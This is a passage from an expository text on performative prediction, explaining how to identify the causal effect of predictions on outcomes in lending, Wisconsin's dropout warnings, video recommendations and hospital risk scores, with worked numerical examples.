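Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem affects every deterministic predictor, one that always gives the same prediction for the same attributes. If predictions affect outcomes, M is not identifiable without further assumptions. For the proof, let f be the deployed predictor and define a second function h(x, d) = M(x, f(x)), which does not depend on d. Every record has d = f(x), so h and M are equal on all the data. They differ under some other predictor, because M does depend on d. The industrial controller's sum a + bk is the linear case. Here a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and k = 0.2.

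*Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests that a lender might solve the problem by predicting default for a given interest rate. This helps only if people with the same attributes have paid different rates. If the rate is a fixed function of the prediction, then, like the prediction, it doesn't vary among people with the same attributes.

### The cost of ignoring the effect

Suppose a lender trains a model on attributes and defaults alone, using records from a time when one predictor set the interest rates, and then relies on it after another predictor has taken over. Let the outcome be g(X_t) + b D_t, where b is the strength of the prediction's effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the model's average loss rises by an amount between

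(γ/2) × b² × Δ² and (β/2) × b² × Δ²

Here Δ² is the average squared difference between the two predictors' predictions, and γ and β are lower and upper limits on how sharply the loss function curves. For squared error both limits equal 2, so the increase is exactly b²Δ². Doubling either the strength of the effect or the distance between the predictors makes the increase four times as large.

In the example, halving the predictions lowers the prediction for x = 0.5 by 0.05. The increase in squared error is 0.5² × 0.05² = 0.000625, the square of the 2.5 percentage points (0.025) by which the old model overestimates the risk. The increase is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two predictors agree for every person.

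### Noise in the predictions

As with the industrial controller, the most reliable solution is to add random noise to the predictions. Suppose applicants with x = 0.5 receive predictions of either 0.08 or 0.12 at random, and 9% of those given 0.08 default, compared with 11% of those given 0.12. Raising the prediction by 4 percentage points then raises the default rate by 2 percentage points, so b = 0.5.

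This method needs no assumption about the form of M, but it requires overlap. Some privacy methods add noise that can take any value, which in principle covers every new model, but noise with a limited range covers only models similar to the old one.

In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation of lenders currently prevents this. If the prediction affects the outcome only through a yes-or-no decision, randomness in that decision is enough to separate the prediction's effect from the facts behind it. Measurement error can also provide randomness. A student's college performance depends on ability, but an admissions model uses only a test score, which differs from ability partly by chance. To use this variation, an analyst has to know how the measurement error is distributed.

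### A predictor more complex than the mechanism

An exact predictor can still reveal its effect if it has a more complicated form than the direct effect of the attributes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a linear mechanism and a quadratic predictor. Let the outcome be ax + bd, with a and b unknown, and let the predictor be d = qx² + rx. An analyst who fits the linear form a′x + b′d must match both the x terms and the x² terms in the data:

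a′ + b′r = a + br

b′q = bq

If q is not zero, the second equation gives b′ = b, and the first then gives a′ = a. If q is zero, only the first equation remains, and it has two unknowns.

If the lender uses d = 0.1x² + 0.1x, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5 as before, the default rate is 0.15x + 0.05x². If the direct effect of debts is linear, the x² term must come from the prediction, so b = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The linear term then gives a = 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. For the same reason, engineers can identify a linear plant under a non-linear controller.

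The general theorem assumes that the attributes' direct effect belongs to a known class of functions that does not contain the predictor, and that the prediction's effect is linear and separate from the attributes' effect. The records cannot confirm these assumptions, because the same default rates would arise if debts had a curved effect and predictions had none. The assumptions are also doubtful for a good model. Real risk is curved, so a predictor trained on outcomes is likely to be curved too.

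### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many systems turn a score into a few categories, and people just above and just below a threshold are almost alike. Suppose the lender charges a single higher rate to everyone with x above 0.6 and the standard rate to everyone else. If 6% default just below the threshold and 8% just above it, the high-risk label adds 2 percentage points to the default rate there. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the outcome would vary smoothly with x if the label did not change.

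By itself, the comparison gives the effect only at the threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that M is identifiable everywhere if the label has the same effect on everyone. The 2 points would then also apply to someone with x = 0.1. A lender with records from only one threshold cannot test whether the effect is the same for everyone.

A cut-off can therefore be informative even though it creates no overlap. However, a cut-off for refusing loans cannot be used this way to learn about repayment, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

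### Experiments with simulated outcomes

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on 195,665 Census records from California. They kept the real attributes, trained a predictor of income, and simulated incomes that depended on both the attributes and the prediction. They then trained a second model to predict income from the attributes and the prediction together, and tested it on incomes simulated under a very different predictor, one trained on randomly shuffled incomes.

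When the original predictor was linear and exact, the second model failed. It relied entirely on the prediction, gave the attributes no effect of their own, and did worse than a model that did not use predictions. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, adding squared terms to the predictor, or rounding its output to four values each fixed this, and the second model then matched the accuracy of one trained directly on data from the new predictor.

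They also varied the predictor's complexity, using small neural networks and an effect strength of 0.5. The mechanism had three hidden units, and including the prediction began to help once the predictor had more than three. With 5,000 training records, errors grew as the new predictor differed more from the old one, so they recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

In another test, which used two Census data sets and a set of credit records, the second model had the wrong functional form. Half of the outcomes equalled the prediction. Accuracy stayed close to the best achievable until the old and new predictors were uncorrelated. When predictions had almost no effect, leaving them out was slightly better.

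These experiments confirm that the methods work on finite data when the assumptions hold, and sometimes when they hold only roughly. They provide no evidence about real lenders, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose the predictions' effect themselves.

### What to record, and what retraining removes

All three methods require a record of each prediction. Without this record, an analyst can learn only the average relation between attributes and outcomes under the old predictor, and the error bound above applies. A lender that kept its old model and all the inputs could recompute the predictions, but it could not recover any random noise added to them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that benchmark data sets rarely include predictions.

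Early rounds of retraining change the prediction for the same x, which makes it possible to estimate the prediction's effect, b. Suppose the lender in the example starts with the prediction d = 0.1x. The default rate is 0.15x, so the next model predicts 0.15x, which raises the default rate to 0.175x. Between these two rounds, the prediction rose by 0.05x and the default rate by 0.025x, so b = 0.5, provided that nothing else changed. Later models approach the stable prediction, 0.2x. Once the model is stable, it makes the same prediction for the same x in every round, so this comparison is no longer possible.

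The method based on complexity also cannot be used when the model is stable. If the model is accurate for every x, then f(x) = g(x) + b f(x), so f(x) = g(x) / (1 − b). The predictor is then a multiple of the attributes' direct effect, so it cannot be more complex than that effect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a model never contradict it. A lender that retrains its model can therefore end up with one that predicts well while in use, yet be unable to forecast the results of using any other. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a more general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

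### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools have the opposite aim from the lender in the example. They use warnings that a student may drop out to make dropping out less likely. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, introduced in 2012, uses more than 40 attributes to estimate each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 eighth-graders.

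The system ranked students well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. It also consistently underestimated the chance of graduating. Successful warnings could cause this underestimation, but an ordinary modelling error could too, so we cannot tell whether the warnings worked by checking accuracy alone.

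The risk labels make a threshold design possible. The system adds a margin of error, about 0.03 for most students, to either side of the score. It labels a student high risk if the whole interval lies below 0.785, low risk if the whole interval lies above it, and moderate risk otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose upper limit was within 0.01 of the threshold, fitting a separate line on each side and measuring the jump between them. They did the same with the lower limit. Both comparisons included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

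| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Students on either side of the threshold had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores near it. For the high-risk label, halving the range of scores gave an estimate of 5.7 points and doubling it gave 2.4, but both confidence intervals included zero. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they cannot rule out that it had no effect.

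The estimate covers only the effect of the label at the threshold. Schools could also see the score, which is nearly the same on both sides, so the comparison would miss any help they gave because of the score. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page, schools could also set their own threshold. Where they did, students on either side of 0.785 may have received the same treatment, which would push the estimate towards zero.

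Perdomo and colleagues looked for effects beyond the label by testing whether adding the system's outputs to students' attributes improved predictions of graduation. The state retrained its models every year, so students with the same attributes could get different scores in different years. Adding the outputs barely changed the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people, which was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without. But the models may have changed too little from year to year for this test to detect an effect.

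Even a precise null result would be hard to interpret. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that no one systematically recorded the help students received. A label might have no effect because the help did not work or because no help followed.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores to decide whom to help. They trained one model on all attributes and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Each model picked out the 11% of students it ranked most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except for those already almost certain to graduate, it would be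 equally effective in either group.

That argument assumes equal benefit, which the threshold study could not test for students far from the threshold. Targeting by school also overlooks struggling students in successful districts. But individual scores were biased too. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the average score was about 0.35 for white students and 0.6 for non-white students, so schools starting with the lowest scores would have helped white students first.

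The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, and told districts it wanted to explore tools that better met schools' needs.

### Randomising predictions to detect an effect

An experiment could separate a prediction's effect from the facts behind it more directly. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that assigns each person one of two predictions by coin flip and compares the outcomes. The coin flip removes the arrow from X_t to D_t, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the predictions. An organisation can run the test while collecting its training data, before it has a model to deploy.

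If p_0 and p_1 are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(p_0 + p_1) − (p_0 + p_1)²] / [2(p_0 − p_1)²]

where 3.84 is the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level. Detecting a rise in graduation from 80% to 85% would take about 440 students per group. This is optimistic, because the formula sets the test statistic for an average sample equal to the cut-off, so about half of such trials would miss the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs about 900.

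The Wisconsin comparison for the high-risk label used a similar total number of students but had only about a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. A threshold study has to estimate the slope on each side of the threshold as well as the jump, which roughly doubled the standard error.

Some effects are too small to detect with a given number of random predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". Their example is an online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Treating position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, they found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and clicks were rare. The test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000 records.

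The test compares averages, so it can miss the effects of a label that helps some people and harms others. A negative result therefore does not rule out an effect, although a positive result is evidence of one. The test also requires giving some students a false risk label and waiting for the outcomes, which in Wisconsin's case would take more than four years.

Randomising whole schools avoids giving students false labels. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Roughly half the schools were randomly chosen to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. Such a trial measures the effect of having the system, including any training and attention that come with it, not the effect of a particular prediction.

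Spillovers between people can also make a prediction's measured effect differ between testing and deployment. Suppose a person's outcome rises by 0.5 per unit of their own prediction and by 0.2 per unit of their friends' average prediction. Randomising individual predictions gives an estimate of 0.5. If friends always have similar predictions, deploying a new model changes both together, so the total effect is 0.7. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a model trained on ordinary deployment data would estimate 0.7, if the other conditions for identification hold.

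### When predictions also change the next step

The 2022 model covers a single time slice and assumes that the distribution of attributes stays the same. In lending, a default increases a borrower's debts, which adds a path from D_t through Y_t to X_(t+1). Suppose in the example that each default raises x by 0.4 and x otherwise stays the same. Starting from x = 0.5, the default rate is 10% under the original predictor and 7.5% if the lender halves its predictions. Under the original predictor, average x then rises to 0.54 and the next default rate is 10.8%. With halved predictions, average x rises to 0.53 and the next rate is 7.95%. Halving the predictions therefore lowers the default rate by 2.5 percentage points in the first period and 2.85 in the second. A forecast that held attributes fixed would miss this increase.

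To forecast later steps, the lender needs to know both M and how attributes change after each prediction and outcome. It can then combine the two with the g-formula. Overlap becomes harder to achieve because a new predictor can produce combinations of attributes that never appeared in the old records.

The Wisconsin scores had this kind of feedback because they used the previous year's attendance, suspensions and test results, all of which a successful warning might improve. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction also based each autumn's preliminary scores partly on the previous year's score, which adds a direct arrow from D_t to D_(t+1).

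Both tests by Perdomo and colleagues therefore leave out part of the system's possible effect. The threshold design compares eighth-graders with nearly equal scores, and the other test holds their attributes fixed. If a warning in seventh grade improved a student's attendance, the eighth-grade data would already include that improvement, and neither test would count it as an effect. Measuring the combined effect of several years of warnings would require variation in the labels in each of those years and a record of how students changed in between.

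## A video platform: estimating what recommendations do to viewers

A school labels a student once a year, but a video platform makes new recommendations every time a viewer returns. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a university researcher, might want to know how much these recommendations change what people watch. The platform could find out with an experiment, but the auditor usually cannot change anything on the platform and has only records of what it recommended and what people watched.

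The records are hard to interpret because recommendations depend on past viewing. Someone who watches many cooking videos gets many cooking recommendations, but would probably have kept watching some cooking videos without them. Cheng and colleagues give conditions under which an auditor can separate the effect of recommendations from viewing that would have happened anyway, even if the platform's recommendations involve no randomness. A narrow estimate can be useful to a regulator because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the effect of any single action available to a platform is a lower bound on its power to steer its users.

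### Viewing, recommendations and shocks

Let X_t be what a person watches in week t and D_t what the platform recommends. Cheng and colleagues assume that

X_t = f(X_(t−1)) + g(D_(t−1)) + ξ_t

D_t = h(X_t) + r(D_(t−1))

The shock ξ_t stands for everything else that changes viewing. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rise in the price of Bitcoin, after which many more people watch videos about cryptocurrency. The function r is the platform's memory, which makes this week's recommendations depend partly on last week's. The graph is the loan graph without S and with an extra arrow from each decision to the next:

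```
X_1 ------> X_2 ------> X_3
 |        /  |        /
 v      /    v      /
D_1 ------> D_2 ---
```

The auditor wants to know the effect of D_2 on X_3. Holding the entire past fixed is the cautious approach, but overlap then fails because D_2 is an exact function of X_2 and D_1 and so never varies among people who share both.

Drawing the time steps separately shows that the auditor doesn't need to hold D_1 fixed. Anything in the past that affects both D_2 and X_3 reaches X_3 through X_2, so holding X_2 fixed is enough. People with the same X_2 can still have different values of D_1, which lead to different values of D_2 because the platform's memory makes D_2 depend on D_1.

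### Two viewers over three weeks

For a linear example, let x(t) be the number of cooking videos a person watches in week t and u(t) the number the platform recommends, both measured as the excess over the person's usual level. Suppose that

x(t+1) = 0.4 x(t) + 0.1 u(t) + shock

u(t) = 2 x(t) + 0.5 u(t−1)

Ten extra recommendations therefore lead to one extra video watched, so the effect the auditor wants to estimate is 0.1 videos per recommendation. Viewers A and B both start at their usual levels. A has a shock of 10 videos in week 1, and B has a shock of 6 in week 2.

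| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing in week 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Recommendations in week 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Viewing in week 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommendations in week 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Viewing in week 3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

In week 2 both watch 6 extra videos, but A gets 10 more recommendations than B because the platform's recommendations still depend on week 1. In week 3 A watches one more video than B. Dividing one video by 10 recommendations gives 0.1, the correct answer. In real records the week-3 shocks would add noise to this comparison, so the auditor would average over many such viewers.

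A comparison that ignores past viewing overstates the effect of recommendations. A third viewer with no shocks gets no extra recommendations and watches no extra videos. B gets 12 more recommendations than this viewer in week 2 and watches 3.6 more videos in week 3, which suggests an effect of 0.3 videos per recommendation. Two-thirds of that estimate comes from B's continuing interest rather than from the recommendations.

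Without memory, the platform would set u(t) = 2 x(t). A and B would then both get 12 recommendations in week 2 and both watch 3.6 videos in week 3. Viewers who watch the same amount would get the same number of recommendations, as with the tank's memoryless controller, so the effect of recommendations on viewing would no longer be identifiable.

Many learning systems have such a memory without anyone designing it. Cheng and colleagues describe a recommender that moves its model only part of the way towards the newest data at each step, so the updated model still reflects the effects of earlier recommendations. A system refitted only to the latest week's data would retain nothing from its earlier models.

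### Why one shock may not be enough

Cheng and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that, in general, the effect of any recommendation is identifiable if shocks occur in each of the two steps before the outcome and the platform is responsive. The auditor needs only one week's records of viewing and recommendations, plus the next week's viewing. In the example, the records can omit week 1 because its shock still affects the week-2 recommendations.

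Both conditions are strong. A shock must be able to take any value. A platform is responsive if r(h(y) + c), the remembered part of the recommendation, can also take any value as past viewing y varies, whatever the constant c. The function must also be smooth, with a matrix of derivatives that has full rank. With one category, responsiveness only requires that the platform reacts to viewing and remembers its reaction. With several categories, the viewing data must also have at least as many dimensions as the recommendations. No real platform literally satisfies these conditions, since nobody watches a negative number of videos. In practice, an auditor can learn only about recommendations in the range produced by shocks that actually occur.

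By the theorem, the effect is also not identifiable under some starting conditions if there are fewer than two shocks. In the example, if shocks happened only in week 2, everyone's recommendations that week would be exactly 2 times their viewing. If they happened only in week 1, the ratio would be 22 to 6 for everyone. In both cases, people with equal viewing would get equal recommendations, so comparing them could not reveal the effect. Two shocks are needed for viewing and recommendations to vary separately.

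### What longer records add

In a linear system, a longer record can replace the second shock. Take viewer A, who had a shock only in week 1, and suppose that the auditor has all three weeks. With a and b as the unknown effects of past viewing and recommendations, the records give

6 = 10a + 20b

4.6 = 6a + 22b

The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. Without the first week, only the second equation remains. Without the platform's memory, the second equation becomes 3.6 = 6a + 12b, which is 0.6 times the first and adds no information. This agrees with the condition Gustavsson and colleagues gave for the tank. A controller that uses one of its own past settings raises the left side of that condition from −1 to 0, which is just enough to satisfy it.

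Once the auditor knows a and b, they can forecast viewing under other rules, provided the system is linear and does not change. If the platform stopped reacting to viewing, a shock of 10 would leave 4 extra videos in week 2 and 1.6 in week 3, compared with 6 and 4.6 at present.

With several categories, the requirement that the platform have some memory becomes a rank condition. Let C denote the matrix of the platform's reactions to current viewing and D the matrix of its memory. For a record with K ≥ 2 past steps, the matrix [DC, D²C, ..., D^(K−1)C] must have full row rank. This means that past viewing must be able to push the current recommendations in every direction through the platform's memory alone.

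Suppose that cooking recommendations respond to cooking videos, and half of each week's cooking recommendations carry over to the next week. Travel recommendations do not respond directly to viewing, but each week they equal half of last week's cooking recommendations plus half of last week's travel recommendations. One extra cooking video then raises both kinds of recommendation by 0.5 a week later, so an auditor with K = 2 cannot tell which kind changed viewing. After another week, the increases are 0.25 for cooking and 0.5 for travel. The proportions now differ, so K = 3 is enough.

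By Theorem 2, this condition is sufficient when a single shock moves all categories independently. It is also necessary if there is no other source of variation. With K = 1, one shock again leaves the effect unidentifiable for some starting conditions.

For K = 2, Cheng and colleagues propose a two-stage regression. The auditor first estimates how week-1 recommendations and week-2 viewing each depend on week-1 viewing, which gives ratios of 2 and 0.6 in the example. The auditor then multiplies week-2 viewing by these ratios and subtracts the results from week-2 recommendations and week-3 viewing. This isolates the part of the week-2 recommendations that comes from memory. Viewer A watched 6 videos in week 2, which leaves 22 − 2 × 6 = 10 recommendations in week 2 and 4.6 − 0.6 × 6 = 1 video in week 3, so the effect is again 1/10 = 0.1.

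### A simulated recommender

To test the non-linear case, Cheng and colleagues simulated a platform with 2,000 users and 1,000 items on four topics. A user's rating of an item depended on a fixed preference for its topic, plus a little noise. The rating was 1 point higher if the topic was among the user's last three recommendations, an effect Cheng and colleagues call an echo chamber. The platform recommended items either at random or using EASE, an existing algorithm that learns from past ratings.

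The study estimated one user's average rating after a recommendation of a topic for which that user's preference was 4.076. With random recommendations, the chance that a given topic was among the last three is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 0.58. Adding this to the preference gives a true average of 4.65. For EASE, the study instead added the share of time the user actually spent in an echo chamber, which gives 4.76. This figure is approximate because the share counts echo chambers on any topic.

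Their estimator applies the g-formula to a single step, averaging over levels of past ratings. They report two sets of results from 751 time steps:

| Recommender | True value | Single estimate, one lag | Single estimate, two lags | Resampled estimate, one lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.65 | 4.58 | 4.56 | 4.61 |
| EASE | 4.76 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 4.74 |

The single estimates apply the formula once to the data. The resampled ones use 40 random redraws of the data and insert the user's overall average rating wherever a combination of past ratings and topic has no records. Cheng and colleagues compare only the resampled estimates with the true values, and they don't explain why the single and resampled estimates differ. With one lag, the original data has no missing combinations, so missing combinations there cannot explain the difference.

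The single estimates are the right ones for judging the plain method, and for EASE they are 0.08 too low, not 0.02. The estimate for random recommendations is too low by almost as much, even though they have no confounding, so bias from past ratings is probably not the main cause of the error. Both sets of estimates are close to the true difference between the recommenders, giving 0.10 and 0.13 compared with 0.11. The resampled estimate was less accurate for a version of EASE that had stopped learning.

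### How many lags to include

With three lags, the plain estimator cannot produce an estimate. Each past rating falls into one of three levels, so there are 3 possible histories with one lag, 9 with two and 27 with three. Under EASE, 4 of the 27 histories were never followed by a recommendation of the chosen topic, and they made up 6.6% of the data. Since ratings lie between 1 and 5, these gaps alone leave the average uncertain by 0.066 × 4, or about 0.26 points, which is more than twice the difference between the two recommenders.

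Three is the correct number of lags here because the echo chamber depends on the last three recommendations. An auditor who includes too few lags may mistake a lasting interest for an effect of recommendations. But including too many leaves too few comparable cases, since K lags require roughly n^K records if one lag requires n.

Filling the gaps only hides this problem. When Cheng and colleagues filled in missing combinations with the average rating, the estimates fell as they added lags, but only because that average was too low. If an extra lag makes little difference, memory may still be long. Going from one lag to two changed the estimate for EASE by only 0.01, even though the system's memory was three steps long.

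Cheng and colleagues also simulated a system with direct effects from two steps back, and compared a method that ignored those effects with one that adjusted for the full history. With 256 records, the method that ignored them had smaller errors once there were about 8 viewing variables, as long as the older effects were no stronger than the recent ones. When the older effects were at least ten times as strong, it had smaller errors only with about 77 variables or more. Ignoring modest older effects can therefore give smaller errors than adjusting for the full history when data are scarce.

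They also tried the method on US avocado sales, with price as the action and demand as the response. One lag and three lags gave nearly the same estimate, that high prices lower demand by about 15%. With nine lags, half of the observed histories were never followed by a high price. The true effect in these data is unknown, so this test shows only how quickly coverage disappears as lags are added.

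An auditor could report estimates using several different numbers of lags, and the share of the data for which no comparison exists. If that share is large, the range of possible answers is more informative than a single figure.

### What platforms' own experiments show

Platforms can measure the effects of recommendations directly. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers at Netflix, where all of them worked. For 60 days in early 2025, the company withheld every improvement to its recommendations from a randomly chosen control group. Subscribers with the improved system watched 0.37% more hours and started 0.62% more plays, and their viewing shifted from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones.

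This is a soft intervention at every step, so it measures the total effect of a changed decision rule, including feedback through later viewing. It does not give the effect of a particular recommendation, and two months of improvements are a small change. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effects of larger changes. It estimates that replacing the current system with an older algorithm would reduce engagement by 4%, and that recommending by popularity would reduce it by 12%. Like an auditor's model, this one allows past viewing to affect present choices, but its developers could check it against randomised changes to recommendations.

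*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence on memory from a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. It studies a 2022 campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For one week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%.

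The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Treated users' feeds also changed. For example, they contained about 4% more gaming videos and fewer videos about books and cars. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that their responses to the reminders then changed its recommendations. Randomisation establishes the total effect but not this explanation. Treated users also watched a larger share of what the platform showed them, which could reflect better recommendations or a change in taste.

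Outsiders can run experiments too if they build their own platform, and *WatchLens* (2026) presents software for doing so. In its case study, viewers returned to the home feed more often when the recommendations on each video's page were more diverse. Such a study can randomise any part of the platform, but it lacks the years of viewing history that shape recommendations on a commercial one.

### Testing the assumptions

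Cheng and colleagues defend short memory by pointing out that platforms retrain their models daily or even hourly, but a frequently retrained model can still have a long memory because its training data may go back years. If viewing depends only on the previous week's viewing and recommendations, holding X_2 fixed is still enough to estimate the effect of D_2, even when the platform has a long memory. The older history also adds useful variation to D_2.

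The main concern is viewers' lasting interests, which a platform may detect from years of data even when one week's viewing does not reveal them. Such an interest then affects both the recommendation and later viewing, even among people with the same X_2. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to X_t, such as the share of a person's clicks in each category. This helps if the added variables capture the interest, but each one makes overlap harder to achieve.

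The persistence that Luo and colleagues found does not show whether viewers' memory is longer than one week, because effects can last for eight weeks in a system with one-week memory if each week's change leads to the next. A better test is whether older viewing still predicts X_3 among people with the same X_2 and D_2. If it does, viewers' memory is longer than the model assumes, or the shocks are related over time.

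Related shocks cause the same kind of error. Suppose viewer A's shock in week 1 came from a televised baking contest, and the final in week 3 leads A to watch 2 more cooking videos. A now watches 6.6 extra videos in week 3 and B still watches 3.6. The auditor divides the difference of 3 by 10 recommendations and gets 0.3, three times the true effect. The Bitcoin example also has this weakness, because interest in a price rise can last for weeks.

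Cheng and colleagues show that Theorem 1 requires only that the final shock have the same average for every combination of X_2 and D_2. Shocks in weeks 1 and 2 may be related to each other, as long as they still provide enough variation. Their linear theorem, however, requires all shocks to be independent.

Additivity is the least plausible assumption for recommendations. In an additive model, ten extra cooking recommendations have the same effect on someone who loves cooking as on someone who hates it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* finds that most of the extra viewing comes from matching titles to the right people rather than from exposure alone. If effects were additive and linear, matching would not increase viewing.

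An auditor can drop this assumption and still average over levels of past viewing, as in the simulation, where effects were not additive. The result is an average for the present audience. It may change when viewing habits change, and the recommendations themselves can change those habits.

### Correcting the platform's own training

A platform that learns from ratings has the same selective-labels problem as a lender, because it gets ratings only for videos it chose to show. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two people who both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both, they rate it highly and get more drama, so the system may never learn that their tastes differ.

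The time-lagged causal graph for the platform includes the system's estimate of everyone's preferences as a variable. Past ratings affect the next recommendations only through this estimate, so holding it fixed removes the confounding. Training weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item to that person, given its estimate at the time. Ratings of unlikely recommendations therefore count more, much as rare decisions do in the doubly robust estimator for loans. The platform can calculate these probabilities, but an outside auditor generally cannot.

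Overlap fails if the platform never recommends the same item twice to one person, because the probability of recommending it again is zero. Krauth and colleagues then replace the missing ratings with ratings from other time steps. They assume that every item had some chance of being recommended to every person at some step, that recommendations do not affect ratings of other items in the same step, and that a person would give an item the same rating at any time, apart from random variation.

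On simulated data with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction lowered the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction. It made different users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but more alike in another simulation. Training on randomly chosen items also made them more alike in the second simulation, which suggests that feedback does not always make recommendations more uniform.

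The assumption of constant ratings rules out the effect an auditor wants to measure. In the graph of Krauth and colleagues, true preferences influence every rating, but no arrow runs from recommendations to later preferences. Their method corrects the platform's estimates of its viewers' preferences, assuming that watching has not changed those preferences. They suggest a version with preferences that vary over time, but they do not test it in their experiments.

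## Hospital risk scores: retraining on data the old score has changed

A hospital risk score estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome, such as an emergency admission, so that doctors can try to prevent it. If they succeed, fewer high-scoring patients have the bad outcome, and a new model trained on the latest records gives similar patients a lower score. Doctors who rely on the new score may then withdraw the care that kept those patients well. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) compares this to flu vaccination. Warnings about flu lead people to get vaccinated, so few fall ill, and the data from that winter make the vaccine seem unnecessary.

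### A graph with two clocks

Liley and colleagues draw a time-lagged causal graph with two time indices. One counts the steps from score to treatment to outcome, and the other counts epochs, the periods during which one model is in use. In their main example, doctors receive scores in January and adjust treatment by February, and the outcome is any emergency admission up to November. Analysts train the next model in December.

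```
Epoch 0    X ------------------------> X' ---> Y
Epoch 1    X ---> D (first model) ---> X' ---> Y
Epoch 2    X ---> D (second model) --> X' ---> Y
```

X stands for a patient's attributes in January, D for the score, X′ for the attributes after any treatment, and Y for the outcome. The analysts never see X′. Most attributes persist, so X also affects X′ in epochs 1 and 2, but the drawing omits that arrow. The first model depends on X and Y from epoch 0, and the second on X and Y from epoch 1. Doctors can change some attributes that the model uses, such as current medication, and some that it doesn't, such as blood pressure.

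Each epoch starts with new patients from the same population, as if the effects of last year's treatment had worn off. The model is the only link between epochs, whereas in the loan graph a person's own attributes link one time step to the next.

The first model estimates a patient's risk when doctors have no score, and the second estimates it when doctors have acted on the first score. Suppose the first model shows that a certain drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take patients off it. In a model that links January prescriptions to that year's admissions, the drug will then appear almost harmless. That estimate is correct for a year in which doctors had the first score, but once the second score replaces it, doctors no longer get the warning and may leave patients on the drug.

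If every patient has a score, the records no longer include outcomes for patients without one. The industrial controller had the same lack of overlap.

### Scores that settle and scores that alternate

Suppose patients with identical records have a risk of 0.6 when no score is used. Suppose also that doctors do more for patients with higher scores, so that each 0.1 of score lowers the risk by 0.05. If every model estimates the current risk exactly, the new score equals 0.6 minus half the old one.

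| Epoch | Score in use | Actual risk, which becomes the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Much later | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The score's distance from 0.4 halves in each epoch, and the scores alternate above and below it. A score of 0.4 leads to treatment under which 40% of these patients are admitted, so the prediction matches the outcome even though their untreated risk is still 0.6. The patients were better off in epoch 1, when the score of 0.6 led doctors to do more for them.

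Now suppose doctors act only on scores above 0.5, and their action cuts the risk to 0.2. They act on a score of 0.6, so the next score is 0.2. Doctors then do nothing, the risk returns to 0.6, and so does the following score. The scores alternate between 0.6 and 0.2 as long as the hospital keeps retraining, and in every second epoch patients with a risk of 0.6 get no extra care.

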